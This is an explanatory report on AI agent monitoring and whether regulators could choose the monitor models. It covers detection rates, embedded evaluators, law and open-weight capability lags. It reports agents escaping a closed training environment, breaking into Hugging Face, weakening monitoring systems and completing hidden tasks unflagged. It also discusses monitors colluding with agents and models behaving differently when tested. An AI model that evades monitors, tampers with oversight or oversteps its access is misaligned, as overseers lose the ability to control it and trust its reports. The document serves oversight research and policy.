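# Can monitor models chosen by outsiders keep pace with frontier AI agents?

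## What is an externally designated monitor, and why would anyone want one?

An AI agent is an AI model that does multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. The companies that build the most capable agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also use them in-house, and their staff could not read everything these agents do. The companies therefore use monitors, separate AI models that review an agent's activity and score how suspicious it is. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that monitoring matters because agents now help with safety research and with training new models, and a misaligned agent (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could use that access to sabotage the work meant to expose it.

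An externally designated monitor is a model that a regulator or another third party chooses or supplies to review an AI agent, and that the company running the agent has to accept. It would give the public a check that does not rely on a company's judgement of its own agents. But the monitor would have to catch misbehaviour by agents that may be more capable than any model the third party can obtain.

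### From a run to an alert

While an agent works on a task, software around it records a transcript of the instructions, the messages, and the tool calls and their results. Some transcripts also include the agent's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The monitor receives the transcript and an instruction on what to look for, and returns a suspicion score. If the score is above a threshold, the run is flagged. A person then reads it, judges whether the behaviour matters and decides what to do.

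*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes an experiment in which monitors gave each transcript a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the run deserved a flag. METR set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, those in which the agent did only its assigned task. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12. One run scored 0.03 and was not flagged, although the agent had carried out a second, hidden task.

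Much of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, accepts a delay for low-risk actions that can be undone, but calls for high-risk ones, such as major cyber attacks, to be blocked before they happen. Checks after the fact can still be quick. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from an environment meant to be closed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

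A large developer may run several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states, not its text), a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the probes take little compute, and OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A random 5% of what the probes don't flag also goes to the next layer, in case they missed something. Activity from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on frontier models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewing model.

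### Catches and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The catch rate is the share of misbehaving runs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other runs it flags. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flagged every run would have a perfect catch rate.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, and 10 of them involve real misbehaviour. A monitor with a catch rate of 80% flags 8 of the 10. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the other 99,990 runs. Reviewers must open about 5,000 cases to find the 8 real ones, or about one in every 626. At ten minutes a case, that takes more than 830 hours.

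Let *p* be the share of runs that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is then *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When misbehaviour is rare, *f* largely determines this share. In the example, a perfect catch rate would add only two real cases, whereas a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cut the number of innocent runs flagged to about 100. The easy way to lower *f* is to raise the threshold for flagging, but that also lets more bad runs through. Improving both rates at once requires a monitor that is better at telling good runs from bad, which is why its capability matters so much.

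The 5% figure suits experiments, but a working system has to produce far fewer alerts for people to handle. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's figures for five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Across tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest level. Even if there were only ten million runs, that is one alert per 10,000 runs. The count covers only alerts that had already passed a severity rating, so it can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, and it doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

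A monitor can also be right to flag an agent that meant no harm. Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events came from agents that misread a request or were too eager to fulfil it.

Both rates apply only to activity that a monitor sees. Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that reaches a monitor. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher put coverage of the company's internal coding traffic at 99.9%, a figure that left out other kinds of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on any misalignment monitors.

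### Who decides what

"Choosing the monitor" sounds like a single act, but it bundles four decisions, and different parties can hold them.

Someone chooses the model that serves as the monitor, and that choice limits what the monitor can notice and determines how much reason anyone has to believe its reports.

Whoever operates the monitor's computers and the software that feeds it transcripts controls whether it is on and what it receives. If a regulator had picked the model but the developer ran it, the model would have been no use in July unless the developer had connected it to those evaluations. The agents might also be able to tamper with it. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened parts of its monitoring during internal coding tasks. If an outsider ran the monitor on its own machines,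 the agents could not reach the model itself, but the outsider would still depend on the developer to send complete transcripts.

Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much review work there is. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares reviewers about 4,000 cases, but the monitor may miss some of the eight it would have caught. A company with a handful of reviewers will probably choose a different threshold from a regulator that fears one catastrophic miss.

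Who receives the alerts may also matter more than it seems to, because flags often pass through further filters before a person sees them. A regulator that chose the monitor model but saw only the alerts left after the developer's filtering would gain little. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those attacks get past later filters to a human reviewer.

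When the developer holds all four, it can reword the monitor's instruction, swap the model or move the threshold whenever it likes. With a designated monitor, two parties are involved, and neither can make such a change without the other's agreement, or at least its knowledge. They may not agree on what the monitor is for. A developer has good reason to look for agents that delete files by accident, while a regulator may care mainly about deception. The wording of the instruction matters in practice, since METR found that monitors quite often noticed odd behaviour and then rated it harmless. The two parties also have to settle who receives alerts first. The developer's engineers can often explain a strange-looking run in minutes because they know what the test was for. The regulator lacks that context, but if it waits for the explanation, it depends on the developer again.

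The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a similar split for audits. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar proposals the developer would typically select and pay the verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. The same objection would apply if an outside body nominally supplied a monitor but the developer picked it from a list.

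### The case for an outsider's choice

Developers have to pay reviewers to check alarms, the monitor uses computing power, and an alarm can halt a training run that the company wants finished. This biases even a developer acting in good faith towards a monitor that raises few alarms. If a company sets its alarm threshold to suit the number of reviewers it employs, its budget determines how much misbehaviour it misses. The bias has limits, because no developer wants its agents breaking into other firms. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models after the September breach, according to Diario TI.

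Outsiders also have trouble checking what a developer reports about itself. GovAI concludes that they cannot assess the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic from what the two companies publish. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its improved system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this result has appeared. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more broadly that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Some outsiders do get access, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its work on internal models at four developers. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI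 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

Another reason to want an external monitor is that it can keep running after a product is released. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the European Union's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. Such a report can be accurate when filed and still miss important risks, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it later receives. The paper suggests that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave in practice. A monitor that runs all the time and sends its alerts to an outside body would supply some of that information.

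An outside body might still do the job badly. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 and offered base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 for senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies. They also found no clear plan for how the office would get the computing power it needs for evaluations. The American counterpart, a small division of the Commerce Department, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the government recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Such an agency might pick a monitor for political reasons, or pick a decent one but lack the staff to read 5,000 flags. LawAI shares the worry about conflicts of interest but prefers compulsory liability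 insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a developer's risks.

### Why "trusted" and "capable" pull apart

Even a well-funded, independent body would have trouble running the most capable models as monitors on its own machines. The leading companies sell access to their best models but don't release the weights, the numerical parameters set by training. An outsider will therefore usually have to use an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

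Two measures help describe the capability gap, which is how much more capable the agent is than its monitor. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

A developer could close the gap by lending its strongest model to the regulator, but the regulator would then have to decide whether to trust it. In this context, a trusted monitor is one that its overseers judge unlikely to mislead them on purpose, often because it is too weak to do so. The term comes from AI control, which is research on how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. *Back to Basics* (2026) notes that nearly all methods in that field rely on a weaker, trusted model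 to produce the suspicion score. Google DeepMind's plans include the same pairing, which Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes as a less sophisticated but trusted model reading an agent's reasoning traces.

A weak monitor is easier to trust because deliberate deception is hard. To shield an agent, a monitor would have to recognise its situation, keep quiet about real misbehaviour and still flag the test cases that its overseers plant. If a model plainly cannot plan this well, its overseers can rule out such deception without knowing its aims. They cannot make that argument for a stronger model, and good test results do not replace it, because a model that can tell tests from real traffic could pass the tests and stay silent afterwards. But stronger models also tend to notice more. METR found that models with longer time horizons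 made better monitors, though agents with longer time horizons were also better at evading them.

OpenAI has favoured capability in choosing its monitors. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most powerful models. A reader asked why the newest AI, if it watches itself, would report its own scheming. The researcher who replied agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure collusion, but thought the strongest models still made the best main monitors for now, with older ones checking every run alongside them. The misbehaviour OpenAI saw came mostly from a fixation on finishing the task, so this is a fair answer for today's agents. It would reassure a regulator less, since a regulator would want the monitor most if agents did start scheming.

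Picking a weak model does not solve the problem either, because a weak model can miss things without having any motive to. In METR's tests, GPT-4 Turbo gave a suspicion score of zero to a run in which the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security holes, and GPT-4o overlooked an unrelated mathematics problem in the middle of a machine-learning task. A commenter on the OpenAI post also pointed out that developers distil their "mini" models from bigger ones, training the small model to imitate the large one, and that misalignment might carry over. An outsider who downloads an open-weight model may know little about how it was trained. The outsider can at least measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour by running it on transcripts where the misbehaviour is known, although *Back to Basics* cites recent work suggesting that such evaluations overestimate how well monitors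 do against more capable agents.

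## What have outside bodies been allowed to do so far?

As of December 2026, no law or published agreement appears to let an outsider choose, supply or run the model that monitors a frontier developer's agents. Some outside bodies are allowed to test models or read internal records, and a few have examined a company's monitoring system from the inside. In every arrangement described below, the developer picks the monitor, operates it, sets the threshold and receives the alerts.

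Inspection still matters because an outside body that cannot see how a company monitors its agents has little basis for asking it to use a different monitor. The terms on which companies admit inspectors also give some idea of what they would accept from a regulator that brought its own monitor.

### What the law allows

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which agents run. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate such a model if the documents a company has supplied do not show whether it is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model) or by other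 technical means, including access to source code, and it can fine a company that refuses.

So a public body can pick the assessor, and the company must give the assessor access. But Article 92 covers evaluating a model, not monitoring what a company's agents do each day. The assessor could give the model test tasks and use its own monitor to read the transcripts, but it would see only the runs it had set up. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no authority over an unreleased model used inside a company.

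Article 93 comes closer to covering monitors. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the company take measures to reduce it. The article doesn't mention monitors, but adopting a better one is arguably such a measure. Even so, the Commission would more naturally ask for a result than specify which model to use as the monitor.

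Two California bills deal with the people who assess AI companies. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits. These bodies could perhaps have required a certain standard of monitoring for certification. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would restrict their conflicts of interest. That might make auditors more credible, but the bill would not give anyone a say over the monitor.

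The FRONTIER Act would give outside bodies a larger role in overseeing AI companies if Congress passed it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July 2026, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The opinion newsletter amuseonx describes the tiers in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of their model weights and their deployment decisions. An independent auditor would check every year whether they followed it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, would also have to retain a licensed verifier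 for ongoing assessment.

The verifier would have a harder task than the auditor, because it would have to judge whether the framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally. A verifier could therefore conclude that a company's monitor was too weak for the agents it monitored. The company would still choose the replacement and receive the alerts.

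The government's power would come mostly from licensing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification and supports the bill, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Fathom also wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill's limited means of early action are a real weakness for monitoring, because an early warning achieves little if nobody outside the company can act on it until the danger is extreme.

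The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This leaves each company to choose its own partner. OpenAI presents its assessment programme as part of its commitments under the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A monitor is a safety control, so the accord plausibly covers assessing monitors, but it does not oblige any company to accept a monitor from outside.

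### Two outsiders and a working monitor

Outsiders have come much closer to a monitor in use through voluntary arrangements. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, its internal documentation, and the monitors' instructions and configuration, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity was monitored and whether an agent could, in principle, disable or subvert the monitoring.

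CNA reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, applies that range only to traffic through OpenAI's Responses API, one of the interfaces to its models, and reports that 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible. If the article is right, OpenAI's published coverage figure of 99.9% for internal coding agents was close to accurate, and the larger gap was in other work that the figure didn't include.

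A monitor can't catch misbehaviour in runs it doesn't see. Suppose misbehaviour is spread evenly over the traffic, and a monitor catches 80% of the misbehaving runs that reach it. It would catch 60% of all misbehaving runs at 75% coverage, and about 75% at 94% coverage. If coverage is 75%, a regulator would gain more by connecting the remaining traffic to the existing monitor, which would raise the share caught to 80%, than by switching to a perfect monitor, which would raise it to 75%. At the upper estimate of 94% coverage, the perfect monitor would do better, catching 94%. An outsider would need to know which situation it was in before arguing over which model to use, and the range of public coverage estimates is too wide to tell.

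The researchers also found several weaknesses that could in principle have let agents escape monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI tightly controlled the exercise. The two researchers were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike evaluators in some earlier reviews, the researchers could not independently disclose what had been redacted. According to The Straits Times, both organisations expect more transparency in future. The findings also became dated quickly, because they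 describe the system as it stood on and before 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it during the researchers' visit.

The pilot weakens the objection to outside monitors that a developer could never let an outsider see how its monitoring works. OpenAI let two researchers see it, under escort, for three weeks. That was enough to find faults, but they had no authority over the system, and a change to the monitor's instructions the following week could have made part of their work obsolete.

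### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Most outside testers had less access than this before the autumn of 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used an API under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR had more access earlier that year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning traces.

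An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

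**Anthropic.** Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that gives more access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal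 what they cover.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at this level, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. NDTV reports that the other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's, so Faculty may not be able to publish what METR could.

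METR is well placed to judge Anthropic's monitors. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR looked for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. The new terms would presumably allow METR to report publicly that a monitor was poor, but they do not entitle it to install another.

In September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

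Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess four claims, which are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Two are about whether training rewards subversion and whether tests can provoke it. The other two matter more for monitoring because they concern whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will receive reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning traces, and it may query unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can still withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

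METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read both the transcripts and the monitoring records. This comes close to testing the monitor, because METR can check whether misbehaviour in the transcripts has a matching alert in the records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two organisations have reached only preliminary agreement on a separate, broader assessment of the monitoring system itself, and they still have to settle its scope.

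Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A follow-up of about eight weeks may come in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. It is useful, but a regulator could hardly treat it as a check on OpenAI.

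### The complaints, and OpenAI's answer

Critics said these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

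This matters for judging a monitor because transcripts and alert records show what the monitor received and what it flagged, but are much less likely to show that a team connected a new tool last week and forgot about the monitor, or that reviewers had stopped taking a certain kind of alert seriously. An engineer might mention either in a chat message. Von Arx says more generally that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

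Apollo is also limited in how it can use such a remark. It may not publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trivial detail or the fact that a monitor had been switched off.

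Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but any auditor would recognise the concern about approval. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the investigations are valuable, but notes that none of the four addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators after the Hugging Face incident. He called the September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

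OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

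There are indeed no standards yet, as Anthropic also says, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are tighter than those Anthropic had given METR a month earlier, when there were no standards either. A better defence is that companies reasonably fear leaks. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk of leaks is a reason to require secure devices and a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor, but a weaker reason for companies to decide which engineers an assessor may talk to.

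### Few people and little money

The assessors are far smaller than the companies they assess. The METR and Redwood pilot took two researchers a total of six working weeks, if both worked full time. Apollo had six people working over four months, which equals two years of work for one person. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

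Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that METR's team at Anthropic is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, while METR's six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The European AI Office might not do better, since it has many other duties.

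Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, or together about $400 million a year. A single company would have to spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. That minimum averages $3.3 billion a year, about eight times what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation.

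The shortage of people is a reason to use an outside monitor, because a model can read far more transcripts than six people can. But the investigators had trouble with their own AI assistants. Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the assistants' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. An outside body that bought a monitor to save on staff would still need people who could tell when it was wrong.

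The source of funding matters as much as the amount. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture may have an indirect financial interest in the result, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI.

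METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to meter model use, so it depends on them for these. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned its independence, citing ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

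More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed minimum conditions for evaluators in a public letter on 18 September. The Straits Times reports that they want evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier companies, have no other significant business with them and take no payment that depends on their findings. The last condition stops a developer from paying for a favourable finding, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract of an assessor that caused trouble. The conditions therefore don't go far enough unless someone else controls the renewal.

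### Who should choose the overseer?

Developers currently choose which outside bodies assess them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes leaving them part of that choice but changing their incentives. The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. If a private body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, even if it were cheaper and more pleasant to deal with.

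The scheme's appeal is that private bodies can pay competitive salaries and revise their methods faster than a legislature can. Fathom similarly defends the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers by arguing that the technology moves faster than any law. Both arguments apply well to monitors, because a statute naming a particular model would be out of date within months, while a licensed body could replace its monitor whenever a better one appeared.

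LawAI's objection to this kind of market is that a verifier has a reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays it. Ball's answer depends on the government noticing negligence and acting on it. That is a lot to assume with monitors, because they typically fail by not raising alerts. A lenient monitor and a well-behaved agent both produce few alerts, and an official may be unable to tell them apart until something goes badly wrong. LawAI's alternative, compulsory liability insurance, relies less on officials noticing problems, and an insurer could make a good monitor a condition of cover. But an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to care about the very largest disasters, which regulators fear most.

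Representative Josh Gottheimer favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the newsletter amuseonx. Government review would remove the problem of developers hiring their own reviewers, but it would rely on agencies that currently have little money and few experts. The newsletter itself warns that if only a handful of organisations qualify as assessors, companies will queue for them, and a new entrant may run out of capital while it waits. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine this market every year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has a related concern that a few entities could end up controlling the oversight.

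A designated monitor would be less scarce than human assessors because many companies could run copies of it at once. But those companies would all share the model's blind spots, so an approved list of several monitors would probably be safer than a single one.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. The six-week and four-month assessments at OpenAI belong towards the lower end. A monitor chosen by an outside body and run continuously on complete transcripts would be one component of the highest level. The outside body would still need a separate way to confirm that the transcripts it received were genuine and complete, because the monitor could not do this by itself.

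These proposals are partly compatible, because the party that chooses the overseer need not be the one that pays it. A public body could assign the assessor, or the monitor, from a list of licensed suppliers, and developers could pay into a common fund without knowing which supplier would get their money. That would meet LawAI's objection and keep the private expertise that Ball and Fathom value. It would also fit Anthropic's stated preference for pooled or government funding. Developers would have to give up the control over people and access that OpenAI kept in November, and so far only Anthropic, with METR, has moved far in that direction.

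## How far behind the frontier would an outsider's monitor be?

Unless a regulator borrows a closed model from a frontier developer, its monitor will in practice have to be an open-weight model. Government testers already run such models without the developer's help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a privately hosted model returns no data to its provider, and the provider cannot change or withdraw it. A developer's confidential transcripts would therefore stay with the regulator, and the monitor would remain the same model that the regulator had tested.

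The drawback is the lag behind the best closed models. Most recent estimates put it at three to eight months, depending on the task and what counts as a match.

### The measured lags

Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

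Epoch calculates the lag for each day in the period. It takes the best open-weight model available on that day and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. To judge significance, Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. If the open-weight model beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as having caught up.

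A four-month lag and an eight-point gap seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises slightly less than 5 points in four months and takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

The main reason is that the lag calculation counts an open-weight model as tied if it has at least a 5% chance of being ahead, whereas the points gap subtracts one best estimate from another. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored almost 8 points more. But the margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may count as level with GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 and came out in December 2025. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months, equivalent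 to 7 points. The small remaining difference probably arises because the frontier rises in jumps rather than smoothly.

Six months is the safer figure for a regulator, because a tie in one resample out of twenty is a weak reason to rely on a monitor.

The rise from seven points to eight means little, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. In its October 2025 table, GPT-5 was almost 6 points ahead of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In its May 2026 table, they were less than 3 points apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that measuring all historical models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, since each benchmark is a product of its time.

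A short lag does not guarantee a small gap in ability either. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched the score of a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the leading closed model had already reached 60. If the frontier jumps a few days after an open-weight release, the lag grows by only those few days, but the agents the monitor has to check become much stronger.

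Some evidence also suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Earlier in the year, it had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test, in which models had to rewrite software tools in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests differ in other ways too, so tuning may not fully explain why the gap was larger on the private one. But a monitor reading an agent's new work is much like a model taking a private test, because it has not seen the material before.

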